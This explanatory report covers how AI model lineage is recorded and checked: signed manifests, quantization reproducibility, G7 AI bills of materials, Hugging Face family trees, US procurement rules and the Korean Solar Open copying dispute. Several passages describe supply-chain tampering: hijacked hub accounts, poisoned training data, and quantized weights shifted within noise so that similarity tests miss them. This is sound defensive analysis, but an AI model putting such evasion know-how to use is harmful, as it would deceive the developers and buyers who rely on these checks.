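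C2PA, an industry standard best known for signed labels on photographs and videos, offers a more direct way to record lineage. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* calls whatever a developer used to make a model its "ingredients". A fine-tuned model or an adapter has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, and the record can identify each by its address and hash. During a long training run, each saved version can list the version before it, so anyone can trace two later releases back to the point where they diverged. The record can also include signed evidence about the hardware and software that produced the model.

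In such a record, the entry for the laptop version of Scribe would list the full-size Scribe, whose own entry would list Heron and the doctors' letters. The hospital in Oslo could follow the hashes back to Heron without running a statistical test on the weights, but only if the company had chosen to list Heron. The company could identify the letters by their hash alone and keep the text private.

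### Who signs and who checks in late 2026

NVIDIA has gone further than the other hubs in signing models. Since March 2025, it has signed all its own models in NGC, its online catalogue, and it calls itself the first major hub to do so. Users verify these models with a certificate they fetch from NVIDIA, so the signatures do not depend on Sigstore logins.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs models just before publishing them. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. One of NVIDIA's illustrations shows the "Signed" badge on a copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. The signature confirms that NVIDIA released this copy, but users have to trust NVIDIA that the weights are the ones Meta produced, unless Meta has signed them as well.

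Progress at Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, is harder to judge. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says the partners have "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but it describes a prototype and an experiment. In the prototype, the hub automatically signed each upload under the uploader's account identity and logged the event. Publishers would not have to learn anything new, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the format.

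In exchange for this convenience, users rely on the hub to track who owns each account. If a hub let strangers claim abandoned names and identified signers only by those names, the new owner of a name could sign as the old one. The signature would then not protect against the attack described at the start of this section. A hub could prevent this by retiring old names or by tying signatures to a permanent account number.

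Sigstore's developers designed it so that Hugging Face could verify signatures on upload or add missing ones. OpenSSF reported no such feature on Hugging Face in its 2025 announcements. In August 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* still described the signing of complete releases as rare on open hubs. A typical Hugging Face user therefore relies on the account name and on requesting a fixed version.

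Checking model signatures lags behind signing models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, found that operators still had to set up signature checks by hand. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* lists the signature check as a separate step for the user. Red Hat, an American software company, supplies a tool that verifies a model before a server program starts, but only for programs the operator has marked. Such tools could improve security more than another signed catalogue would, since a bank that never checks NVIDIA's signatures gains nothing from them.

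### False claims and missing parents

Google's guarantee to users holds only if nobody has compromised the systems on which the developer trained the model. If an attacker corrupts the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign a corrupted model. A developer can also lie about the data, in which case the signature shows only who made the false claim. CoSAI accepts this and has users decide which signers to trust, withdrawing that trust from any who make false claims. The risk of losing users' trust is a real deterrent for an established company like NVIDIA, but a weak one for someone who has just opened an account.

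A more common problem is that a derivative's files no longer match the original signature, so each new developer has to sign the new files. CoSAI encourages developers to chain signatures, so that each one refers to its predecessor, but a developer can leave the reference out. This matters because most people who run a model on their own computer use a quantized copy that a third party made.

The third party can sign the copy, but that does not show that it is a faithful conversion of the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether an outsider could find out by repeating the conversion. They describe quantization as a function:

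*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

Here *Q* is the quantized file and *W* is the full-precision weights. The recipe *θ* sets how many bits each part of the model gets, *C* is the calibration data used to identify which weights matter most, and *M* covers other parts such as the tokenizer. *E* is the computing environment, including the version and settings of the conversion program. Someone who knows all five inputs can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the quantized file is exactly what an honest conversion would have produced.

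In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded all five inputs. The full-precision weights and any calibration data were available for 148, but none described the computing environment completely, and GGUF has no field for it.

That zero makes the situation look worse than it is, since an outsider can sometimes guess the missing details. The two researchers tried to reproduce files from four repositories of Qwen models. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the main four-bit files. Once they supplied one setting of the conversion program and, for some models, the exact recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. They also found a setting that gave identical output on every type of machine they tested and made the model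 only 0.06 per cent worse at predicting text. Publishers could therefore make most of these files checkable with very little effort, mainly by documenting how they made them.

An exact match is worth the trouble because a similarity test can miss tampering. A similarity score of 0.998, like that of the quantized Mistral model mentioned earlier, is good evidence of descent. But Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could shift up to about 0.2 per cent of the quantized weights by one step, or 14 million weights in a model with seven billion, and stay within the ordinary variation between computers. Their statistical test did not detect a more targeted change at all. Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the conversion, and it would not reveal a flaw in the original weights.

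### A public list of signers

A certificate in Sigstore's public log contains the signer's login identity, which may be an email address. For a company, publishing that identity is the purpose of the log. A hobbyist who publishes under a pseudonym, or a researcher whose government disapproves of the work, may not want a permanent public link between an email address and a model. Because the log resists alteration, nobody can quietly delete the entry later.

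Such a developer can sign with an ordinary key instead, and a company can run a private Sigstore service for its own staff. OMS accepts both, but outsiders can then no longer audit the signatures. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* describes a planned redesign of Sigstore with a new type of log entry that would protect users' privacy.

The log records who signs a model but not who runs it. The proof comes with the model, so the hospital in Oslo can check Heron's signature without telling the log's operator that it uses Heron. A government could require signatures on the models it buys without learning about anyone else's use of them. But if it required everyone who uploads a model to sign through a public log, it would create a register of developers.

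### Signatures that have to last

Most current signatures, including Sigstore's default type, rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Anyone with such a computer could work out a publisher's secret key from the public one and forge signatures. *AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calls the danger "harvest-now, forge-later" because an attacker can collect signed models today and produce counterfeits once such a computer exists.

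Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) gives the example of software that stays in use for 20 years while its signature becomes untrustworthy within 10. Few language models will be used for that long, but the concern is more serious for a model built into a medical device, or for a signature that may later serve as evidence of who released a model first.

The main replacement is ML-DSA, a signature method that the US government standardised to resist attacks by quantum computers. At the middle of its three security levels, a signature is 3,309 bytes, compared with about 70 for the type Sigstore uses now. The difference is trivial next to a 15-gigabyte model, but a public log has to store many signatures and certificates. In *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, Conner (2026) compares three ways to add ML-DSA.

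| Design | Added protection | Size of the signature file | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present Sigstore | None | 6.5 KB | A quantum computer could forge certificates and log records |
| A second signature on log records | The log | 16.9 KB | Forged certificates remain possible, though the log can expose them |
| A second signature in every certificate | Certificates | 43.6 KB | Certificates grow about tenfold |
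| One signature for a whole batch of certificates | Certificates | 15.1 KB | All users must update their software, and signers wait for a batch to fill |

Sigstore could combine the first of these designs with either of the others. With any of them, the publisher also needs a quantum-safe key to sign the model itself. Conner left the choice of design and the timetable open in 2026.

Some of the preparation for quantum-safe signing is complete. Most parts of Sigstore's software used to have a single signing method built in, and Trail of Bits helped change this so that operators can choose from an approved list. The operator's settings determine which method is accepted, because attackers have exploited other systems that let a signed file specify how to check it. Publishers can also protect their older models before the design is final. While the current signatures are still trustworthy, a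 laboratory can verify its stored copy of a model and sign the same manifest again with a quantum-safe key.

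## The G7 guidance on bills of materials for AI

A signature can show who vouches for a record of a model's lineage, but buyers can compare these records only if developers agree on what to include. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, including CISA in the United States, published their first joint list of what an AI bill of materials should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), led by Italy and Germany, drew up the list between August 2025 and February 2026.

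The idea comes from ordinary software. Most programs contain components that other people wrote, and a software bill of materials lists them. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to see which of its programs need repair. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (July 2026) updated the general contents of such lists. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), one of CISA's partners in that update, notes that AI systems may need additional elements, which the G7 list offers.

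### Fifty elements in seven groups

| Group | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: its author, version, date and signature |
| System | 9 | The whole product: its name, maker, components and flows of data |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, maker, hash, licence, training and lineage |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
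| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs to run |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certificates and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

Among the 13 elements for models, lineage shares one, "Model description", with the model's capabilities and limitations. A developer will probably fill that element with free text, and software cannot easily tell when free text leaves out the parent model. The metadata group has a better place for lineage, an element that records when one component includes another or largely derives from it. The working group also counts a model used for distillation as a predecessor, so a list that a developer fills in honestly can record a link that a comparison of weights would miss.

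A bill of materials can name several producers for one model, including the companies that pretrained and fine-tuned it. For Composer 2, Anysphere could have named both itself and Moonshot as producers, and readers could then have applied whichever definition of origin suited their purpose.

Someone other than a product's producer can write its bill of materials. For example, a hospital could hire a consultant to write one for a program it already owns. The working group keeps "author" and "producer" separate so that readers can tell who supplied the information. An author who has no access to the model file enters its hash as unknown.

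Nobody has to write such a list or give it to a customer, and the working group describes its elements as "not mandatory" and open to revision. The American law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), contrasts them with parallel duties under the European Union's AI Act, which will bind companies once in effect. Keeping a good list may help a company meet some of those duties.

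The working group expects security teams to connect the lists to vulnerability scanners and security advisories, and concedes that a list is of little use by itself. It considered adding an element that records how much a system can decide on its own, but left it out. For a coding agent such as Composer 2, which can run commands, that information might matter as much to a buyer as the name of the base model.

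### The entry for a fine-tuned model

The company in Lyon could describe the model inside its dictation program as follows. The details are invented, and the entry uses only some of the 50 elements.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The dictation program, version 2.1, from the company in Lyon |
| Model | Scribe, four-bit version |
| Model producers | The company in Lyon (fine-tuning and quantization); the Canadian laboratory (pretraining) |
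| Hash | The hash of the four-bit file and the name of the hash method |
| Lineage | Quantized from full-size Scribe, which the company fine-tuned from Heron, first release |
| Dataset | Doctors' letters; private; contains medical records |
| Licence | Heron's licence and the company's own terms |
| Known vulnerabilities | A link to the company's security notices |
| Author of the list | The company in Lyon, with its signature |

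If a researcher later finds a flaw in Heron, the hospital in Oslo can search its lists for that name and learn that it should test the dictation program. It can do so without telling the company, the laboratory or any government which software it runs.

The company has to write the entry in a standard format to make it searchable. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, lists SPDX and CycloneDX as the two most common formats. The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX, and CycloneDX comes from the software security foundation OWASP and the standards body Ecma.

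SPDX 3.0 stores the link between parent and child as a separate record. The company writes one record for Heron, one for Scribe, and a third stating that Scribe is a descendant of Heron. Another link can connect Scribe to the doctors' letters as its training data. In CycloneDX, the parent goes inside the child's entry. The company adds Heron, with its version and hash, to the list of ancestors in the "pedigree" section of Scribe's record.

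The SPDX design suits an investigator linking two models that others have already described, because adding a link does not require editing either description. With CycloneDX, anyone who receives Scribe's entry also receives its ancestry. In both formats, the basic link shows only that one model descends from another. The company has to explain elsewhere in the record whether it fine-tuned, merged or quantized the parent.

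### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest existing record of lineage, the family trees on Hugging Face, is much simpler than either format. The trees are built from `base_model`, an optional setting at the top of model cards that holds the parent model's address (the publisher's account name and the model's name). An uploader who has merged several models can list them all.

The setting holds a name rather than a hash, so it does not identify one fixed set of weights. The parent's publisher can later replace the files under that name. If the publisher abandons the account and a stranger claims it, as Saraf and Balassiano did in their demonstration, the child models could appear to descend from the stranger's model.

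Most uploaders leave the setting blank. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on storing models more compactly, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the hub in March 2026 and found information about the model's family in only 25.8 per cent. Popular models had better records, but even among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3 per cent lacked this information. Among models below the 40th percentile for downloads, the share without it stayed above 88 per cent.

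A blank entry can mean that the developer trained the model from scratch, but earlier counts of fine-tuned models suggest this is rarely the reason. Completed entries are also unreliable because uploaders often copy another model's card, including its claims about ancestry, or edit the settings in ways that break the record of the model's true descent.

Some of the missing information is elsewhere on the card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a test on 2,055 derivatives with known parents, using cards without the settings block. A simple program guessed that the first model name in the remaining text was the parent, and it was right 54.2 per cent of the time. A trained method that used only the hub's network of links between models and other items ranked the right parent first in 44.2 per cent of cases.

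Hugging Face could run such a program on every blank entry and ask the uploader to confirm the result. The program would probably do worse on these entries than in the test, since people who skip the setting may write less in general.

These gaps will carry over into automatically generated bills of materials. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes a program that builds bills of materials from the hub's own data, including the base model, and leaves missing fields empty. Deleted models can also leave gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), which tries to reconstruct missing records, groups deleted and private models with those that have no configuration file, because there was no configuration to read for any of them.

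In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, which gives it control of a record in which it appears. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, some of which, according to SecurityWeek's *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. Nvidia therefore has a commercial interest in how the hub displays ancestry, though there is no evidence that it has altered or hidden any entries.

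Anyone can copy the public entries at little cost, and several research groups already have. If a university or government archive saved them every month, it could later show whether someone had changed them. Nobody outside the company can check the download logs this way. Nvidia could use those logs to see which models its chip customers are trying out, and they are far closer to a register of users than the family trees are.

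### What American buyers can demand

Federal purchasing rules now give some sellers a reason to fill in these gaps. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. The order, which became public only in October, also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. It exempts purchases by the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

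Most of the department's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* lists the storage of data in China, the collection of account holders' personal details and critical flaws in the iPhone app. None of these problems affects an agency that runs a DeepSeek derivative on an American server. The department also warned that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, a problem that could affect a derivative.

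According to the law firm Wiley in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), a contractor whose civilian contract includes the relevant clause must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it or its subcontractors supplied or used such products. It must report any it finds within three business days. A contractor that used Rakuten AI 3.0, whose configuration files pointed to DeepSeek V3, would therefore need to ask about the model's ancestry as well as its publisher.

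An inquiry of this kind is only as reliable as the records that suppliers keep. The order's wording, "developed using DeepSeek implementations", is also ambiguous. It seems to cover a product that runs a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, but a lawyer could argue either way about a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

Other purchasers ask for the bill of materials itself. Contractors that want to work on Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, will need detailed bills of materials covering every level of their supply chain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

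The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash issued a report in November 2026 with 12 recommendations, which Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises. They recommend extending the DeepSeek ban to all Chinese-developed models and barring recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on such models. They also propose an AI bill of materials, which would let companies and agencies see which models their systems contain, and standards for identifying a model's origin. Congress has not enacted any of the recommendations.

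Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the ban would cover work on federal contracts. Its effect on contractors would depend on how Congress defines origin. If Congress defined it by the model from which the weights descend, a contractor could break the rule when one of its programmers used Composer 2 to write code for an agency, even if no Chinese model ever ran on a government computer. Congress would do better to settle the standard of origin and the bill of materials first, because otherwise many contractors would have to certify a model's origin without being able to find it out.

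American carriers bought Chinese telecommunications equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee cite this as a warning and argue that renamed models will be much harder to find than radio equipment. That is a strong argument for keeping lists of models, whatever one thinks of the ban, because a list is easy to make while a company is choosing its models but hard to reconstruct ten years later.

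### Why few sellers supply a list

Friedman and Leiserson attribute the shortage of AI bills of materials to circular incentives. Buyers do not know what to request, so sellers have little reason to collect the information, and toolmakers do not know what to build. Friedman led the American government's work on software bills of materials for years, so he is not neutral about their value, but he has seen how slowly an industry adopts them.

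In the memo, the two argue that the G7 list does not solve this problem. An optional list gives buyers no minimum to insist on, and elements such as "security controls" are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in quite differently. They suggest starting with nine fields for each model, including lineage, which is recorded separately from the model's original developer and the supplier that delivered it.

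They think working on the format alone is risky, because experts with no customers waiting could discuss it for years. But if governments required the lists before anyone had agreed on the contents, each buyer would ask for something different, and sellers would oppose the lists altogether. So they propose doing both in stages. Governments would first require sellers to know what is in their products and answer questions about it. Meanwhile, a working group of developers, buyers and researchers would agree on what a list should contain. Their model legislation allows 540 days for that and another 180 to write the list into purchasing rules, about two years in all.

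The first stage has precedents. The payment card industry requires companies to inventory the software components in their systems but does not prescribe a format. A law for the 2023 fiscal year requires federal contractors to certify that they do not use components from three Chinese chip companies. The DeepSeek order places a similar duty on AI suppliers, which suggests that the government can begin without waiting for a perfect format.

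### A seller who lies

Sellers write their own lists, so a dishonest seller can leave out the parent model. Friedman and Leiserson consider it an advantage that a buyer can easily check whether a list exists and has the right form. This check helps against carelessness, but a false list can also pass it.

Legal liability is a better answer. Anysphere made no false statement when it kept silent about the base model of Composer 2. A compulsory lineage field would have forced the company to name Kimi, write "unknown" or lie. It could hardly have written "unknown" about a model its own engineers had chosen. If it had lied in a sales contract, the buyer would have had to prove only that the list did not match the product, not that the hidden model had done any harm.

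Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive part of the money. The engineers who fine-tuned a model always know which base model they used, so they could report a contractor that hides it.

Liability deters a seller from lying only if the seller fears exposure. Suppose a company would gain $2 million by hiding a base model and lose $10 million if exposed. Lying is then profitable only if the chance of exposure is below one in five. A government can make lying unprofitable by raising the penalty or by testing just a sample of products.

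SecurityWeek describes two tools for such spot checks, one from Cisco that examines a model's weights and one from VAIL that examines its behaviour. Both showed that the Nemotron models built on Qwen's weights were much more similar to Qwen than chance would predict. The researchers chose these models because they already knew of the connection. The result is good evidence that signs of ancestry can survive further training, but it doesn't establish how often the tools would report a link between unrelated models.

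A buyer of Composer 2 could not use a tool that needs the weights, because Anysphere keeps them private. A contract could require the seller to let an independent laboratory examine the model and report only whether its declared parent is correct.

These measures don't work well against someone who faces no consequences for a false entry, such as an anonymous uploader on Hugging Face who has no contract with the people who download the model. If the uploader falsely presents a derivative as an original model, a company that builds on it will unknowingly pass on the false entry. The company at the end of the chain is still the right one to hold responsible, because it has a customer and a reputation to protect, and it can choose a base model with better records.

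### Small developers and trade secrets

A hobbyist who quantizes a model in an evening cannot reasonably fill in 50 elements. Friedman and Leiserson recommend asking only for information that a supplier can readily obtain, which is true of most of their nine model fields. The hobbyist can copy the parent model's name and licence from the hub, and a program can compute the hash. Information about datasets is harder to provide, because a collection of documents may change every day, and a small developer may not know where a public dataset originally came from.

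Governments can avoid most of this burden by applying the duty to sales rather than uploads. A hobbyist who uploads a model then does not have to provide a list. If a company uses that model in a product for hospitals, the company has to supply the missing entries or choose another model. Governments do not need a register of developers for this rule.

Large companies object for a different reason. According to Friedman and Leiserson, many of the biggest commercial developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets. Naming a good base model can help a competitor, who could start from the same weights without having to search for a suitable model. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep the field and have the seller state openly that the information is missing. Buyers can then decide whether the gap is acceptable for their use, for example allowing it in a program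 that sorts recipes but not in one that controls a power station.

A seller can also protect its secrets by certifying that its product contains no DeepSeek model, without naming the model it does contain. The certificate satisfies the present order and reveals very little. But if researchers find a flaw in Qwen the following month, the buyer has to ask the seller whether the product contains Qwen and wait for a reply. With a full list, the buyer could check the same afternoon.

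## The dispute over whether Solar Open copied a Chinese model

A bill of materials lists a parent model only if the developer enters one. If the developer claims to have trained the model from scratch, an outsider who doubts the claim has to examine the weights. In January 2026 the head of a South Korean company publicly analyzed a competitor's weights, made a statistical error and accused the competitor of copying a Chinese model.

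The competitor, Upstage, led one of five groups that the Ministry of Science and ICT had been supporting since August 2025. Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* explains that the government wanted to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. Each group therefore had to train its model from random weights rather than another developer's. The ministry planned to drop one group after an evaluation in mid-January. On 30 December Upstage presented its entry, Solar Open 100B, an open-weight model with 100 billion weights.

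Two days later Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open was a derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. His main evidence came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the numbers passing through a model to keep them in a steady range. In both models, each such step multiplies 4,096 numbers by as many learned weights. Ko found that these weights were almost identical in the two models, as measured by cosine similarity. KoreaTechDesk put the similarity at 96.8 per cent, while *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, Sionic AI's own later account, gives the original figure as 0.99.

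### Upstage's reply

On 2 January Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, invited about 70 people from industry and government to a briefing, and about 2,000 more watched online. According to Digital Today, he showed them training logs (records the training program writes as it runs) and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). He also answered the accusations one by one.

Kim said that LayerNorm accounts for only about 0.0004 per cent of the model. This is correct, since two sets of 4,096 multipliers in each of 48 layers come to roughly 393,000 weights out of 100 billion. He also said that the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different from other models. This second claim does not follow, because Ko had not compared the rest. If the multipliers had matched, their small share would not have mattered, because two developers would not arrive at the same 393,000 numbers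 by accident.

Critics had also said that Solar Open reused another model's tokenizer. Kim replied that Solar Open's vocabulary has 196,000 entries and the other model's about 150,000, and that the two share about 80,000. He gave the overlap as 41 per cent, compared with more than 70 per cent for tokenizers of the same family. That figure is the share of Solar Open's vocabulary, and the same 80,000 entries make up about 53 per cent of the smaller one. Tokenizers are also weak evidence of lineage. Cisco, which makes a tool for testing lineage, leaves them out of its score because developers who train models separately often use the same tokenizer.

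Kim responded to the charge of copied code by saying that Upstage could not have reused another company's training code, because developers keep it private. The code that runs the finished model did include parts of an open-source Hugging Face project, as the licence allows, and Upstage had since corrected the credit. The critics were right about the crediting error, but it was not evidence of where the weights came from.

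Ko apologised on 2 January, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, which quotes him as regretting that he had raised suspicions "without rigorous verification". Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the dispute ended after three days and that the government called the dispute a necessary step for Korean AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry still intended to do its own check of the model before the evaluation. On 15 January, the ministry let Upstage through to the next round.

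### Why unrelated models looked alike

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction. An investigator multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

The result is 1 if one list is a scaled-up copy of the other and 0 if the two are at right angles. Many people read a value near 0 as "unrelated" and a value near 1 as "copied", which works only for lists whose entries average about zero. LayerNorm multipliers are mostly positive, so it doesn't work for them.

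Suppose two developers train separately, and the multipliers in each model have mean *m* and spread (standard deviation) *s*. Because the lists are independent, the product of two matching entries averages *m*². The square of a single entry averages *m*² + *s*². With *d* entries, the top of the fraction is therefore about *dm*² and the bottom about *d*(*m*² + *s*²), which gives

cos(*a*, *b*) ≈ *m*² / (*m*² + *s*²)

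For *m* = 1 and *s* = 0.2, this is 1/1.04, or about 0.96. Two unrelated models whose multipliers varied by about a fifth around their average would therefore score close to Ko's 96.8 per cent.

To remove the effect, the investigator subtracts each list's mean from its entries before computing the cosine. The result is the Pearson correlation, which averages zero for independent lists. For lists of 4,096 entries, chance typically moves it about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, above or below zero. Subtracting the means can change the result substantially. For example, the lists (1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 but a correlation of −0.8, because each above-average entry in one list is paired with a below-average entry in the other.

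After the apology, Sionic AI repeated its comparison this way and added two models as controls, Phi-3.5-MoE and INTELLECT-3. Microsoft trained Phi-3.5-MoE independently. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* confirms that INTELLECT-3 was trained from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air.

| Pair | Relation | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
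| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and derivative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar Open is more similar to Microsoft's model than to the Chinese one by Ko's original measure. If he had tested one unrelated model before publishing, he would have seen that his result was not evidence of copying.

Cosine similarity also ignores overall size, so it missed a difference between the models. The multipliers Sionic AI plotted average about 1.0 in GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, but only 0.3 to 0.4 in Solar Open. A developer fine-tuning GLM in the ordinary way would have had no reason to shrink them all by more than half.

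The new analysis doesn't fully clear Solar Open, and Sionic AI doesn't claim it does. Someone who had copied GLM and wanted to hide it could reset the multipliers, which are a tiny part of the model, and retrain them. The correlation would then be near zero even though the rest of the weights came from Zhipu. Sionic AI recommends methods that examine more of the model.

### Naver's borrowed encoder

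The ministry announced its results on 15 January and dropped two groups instead of one. Venture Square reports that NC AI was dropped for low scores, while Asia Business Daily attributes its exit to a lack of originality. Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company, had good scores and failed only on originality.

Naver's model processed images with a vision encoder, a component that turns each image into numbers the language model can use. Naver had taken this encoder, including its weights, from Alibaba's Qwen. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that an analyst measured a cosine similarity of 99.51 per cent between Naver's encoder and Qwen's. Naver then admitted using Alibaba's encoder.

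This number is almost the same as Ko's, but it came from a real copy. Most of an encoder's weights are in large matrices whose values average close to zero. With *m* near 0, the formula above gives a similarity near 0 for independent models, so a score of 99.51 per cent on those matrices would be very strong evidence of copying. But Naver's admission settled the matter, as Anysphere's had for Composer 2.

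According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the ministry allows developers to use open-source tools but requires them to train the whole model from scratch. It also bars outside licences that limit the country's control over the model. Upstage's use of Hugging Face code was therefore acceptable, while Naver's use of trained weights was not. This standard is sensible, partly because outsiders can detect borrowed weights in the finished model, though usually not borrowed ideas.

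The rule is harder to apply to a model with several parts. Naver developed most of its model itself and also had its own vision encoder that it could have used instead. Asia Business Daily reported that the government was considering clearer criteria for the second round, possibly with a graded score. Naver declined to try again, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*.

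Although Naver failed the test, in September the ministry chose a Naver-led group of 32 companies and institutions to build a separate model for cybersecurity, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). Upstage passed the second evaluation in August with Solar Open 2, the successor to Solar Open. Choi (2026), in a Korean report on that evaluation, writes that the ministry will choose two winners from the remaining three groups at the end of the year.

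### Tests that use more of the weights

A sounder test has to separate what a model inherited from what all trained models have in common. In their 2025 paper *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford do this by shuffling the order of the units inside a layer. Renumbering the units and adjusting their connections to match doesn't change what the model computes. Models trained separately end up with unrelated orders, while a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order.

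The investigator therefore measures the similarity of the two models, then shuffles the units of one and measures again, perhaps 99 times. If the original order scores higher than every shuffled version, the chance of that result for independent models is at most 1 in 100. This test removes LayerNorm's misleading effect because the multipliers have the same mean in any order, so they raise the shuffled scores as much as the original.

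A thief can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units, so the Stanford researchers use a second test that first pairs up units in the two models that respond alike to the same text. This test does not give an exact probability, but it also works when the two models differ in size. It identified which parts of Llama 3.1-8B were kept when Meta pruned that model to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

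Thakur and Khoury's test, which separated every derivative from every unrelated model in their trials, avoids the shuffling problem in another way. Modern language models consist of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. The test multiplies together the matrices that carry numbers into and out of a block. Renumbering the units between these matrices doesn't change the product, so shuffling them doesn't affect the test. On four public model families, a plain comparison of weights by cosine similarity lost about 95 per cent of its signal after the same shuffling.

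The researchers then faced their own version of Ko's problem. In any trained model of this kind, part of the product lies along the identity matrix (the matrix that leaves its input unchanged), which makes even unrelated models look slightly alike. The researchers subtracted this part and compared only the remainder. In their trials on small language models, this reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

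They also compared Llama 2 with ten public models of the same shape. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored above 0.99, and none of the seven independent models scored more than 0.0004. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored only 0.336. That is still far above the independent models, but it suggests that a long second phase of training, like the one Anysphere gave Kimi K2.5, can remove much of the evidence.

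A clear gap in scores does not prove that the error rate is low. The two researchers call a suspect related if it scores higher than every independent model they have. With *n* independent models, this rule guarantees only that the chance of a false accusation is at most 1/(*n* + 1). With seven models, that limit is 1 in 8, which is far too weak for a public accusation. Lowering it to 1 in 100 would take 99 independently trained models of the same shape, and for large models nobody has that many.

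The test could not have settled the Korean dispute either. It works only on two models with the same number of layers and the same width, and Sionic AI lists 48 layers for Solar Open and 46 for GLM-4.5-Air. For the same reason, the test cannot compare a derivative with its original if the developer has added or removed a layer.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, is less strict. It combines five comparisons of the weights into a score between 0 and 1, skipping any that the two models' shapes do not allow. Two comparisons use the embeddings, the vectors that represent each entry in a model's vocabulary. One compares the vectors' positions relative to each other, and the other compares their lengths. A third compares how the size of the weights changes from layer to layer, and a fourth compares a sample of the weights directly. The fifth uses the normalization layers, the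 same weights that misled Ko. These weights are useful for recognising a derivative, as INTELLECT-3 shows, but only after an investigator has removed what all models share.

Cisco tested the kit on its own set of 111 pairs of models, 55 of them related, and counted a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The kit missed four related pairs, in which a developer had shrunk the derivative model drastically or rebuilt its vocabulary. It did not falsely link any of the 56 unrelated pairs, but with so few trials the true rate of false links could still be as high as 5 per cent. In its "scan" mode, the kit compares one model with a database of about 150 base models, so at that rate a user could get seven false matches from a single scan.

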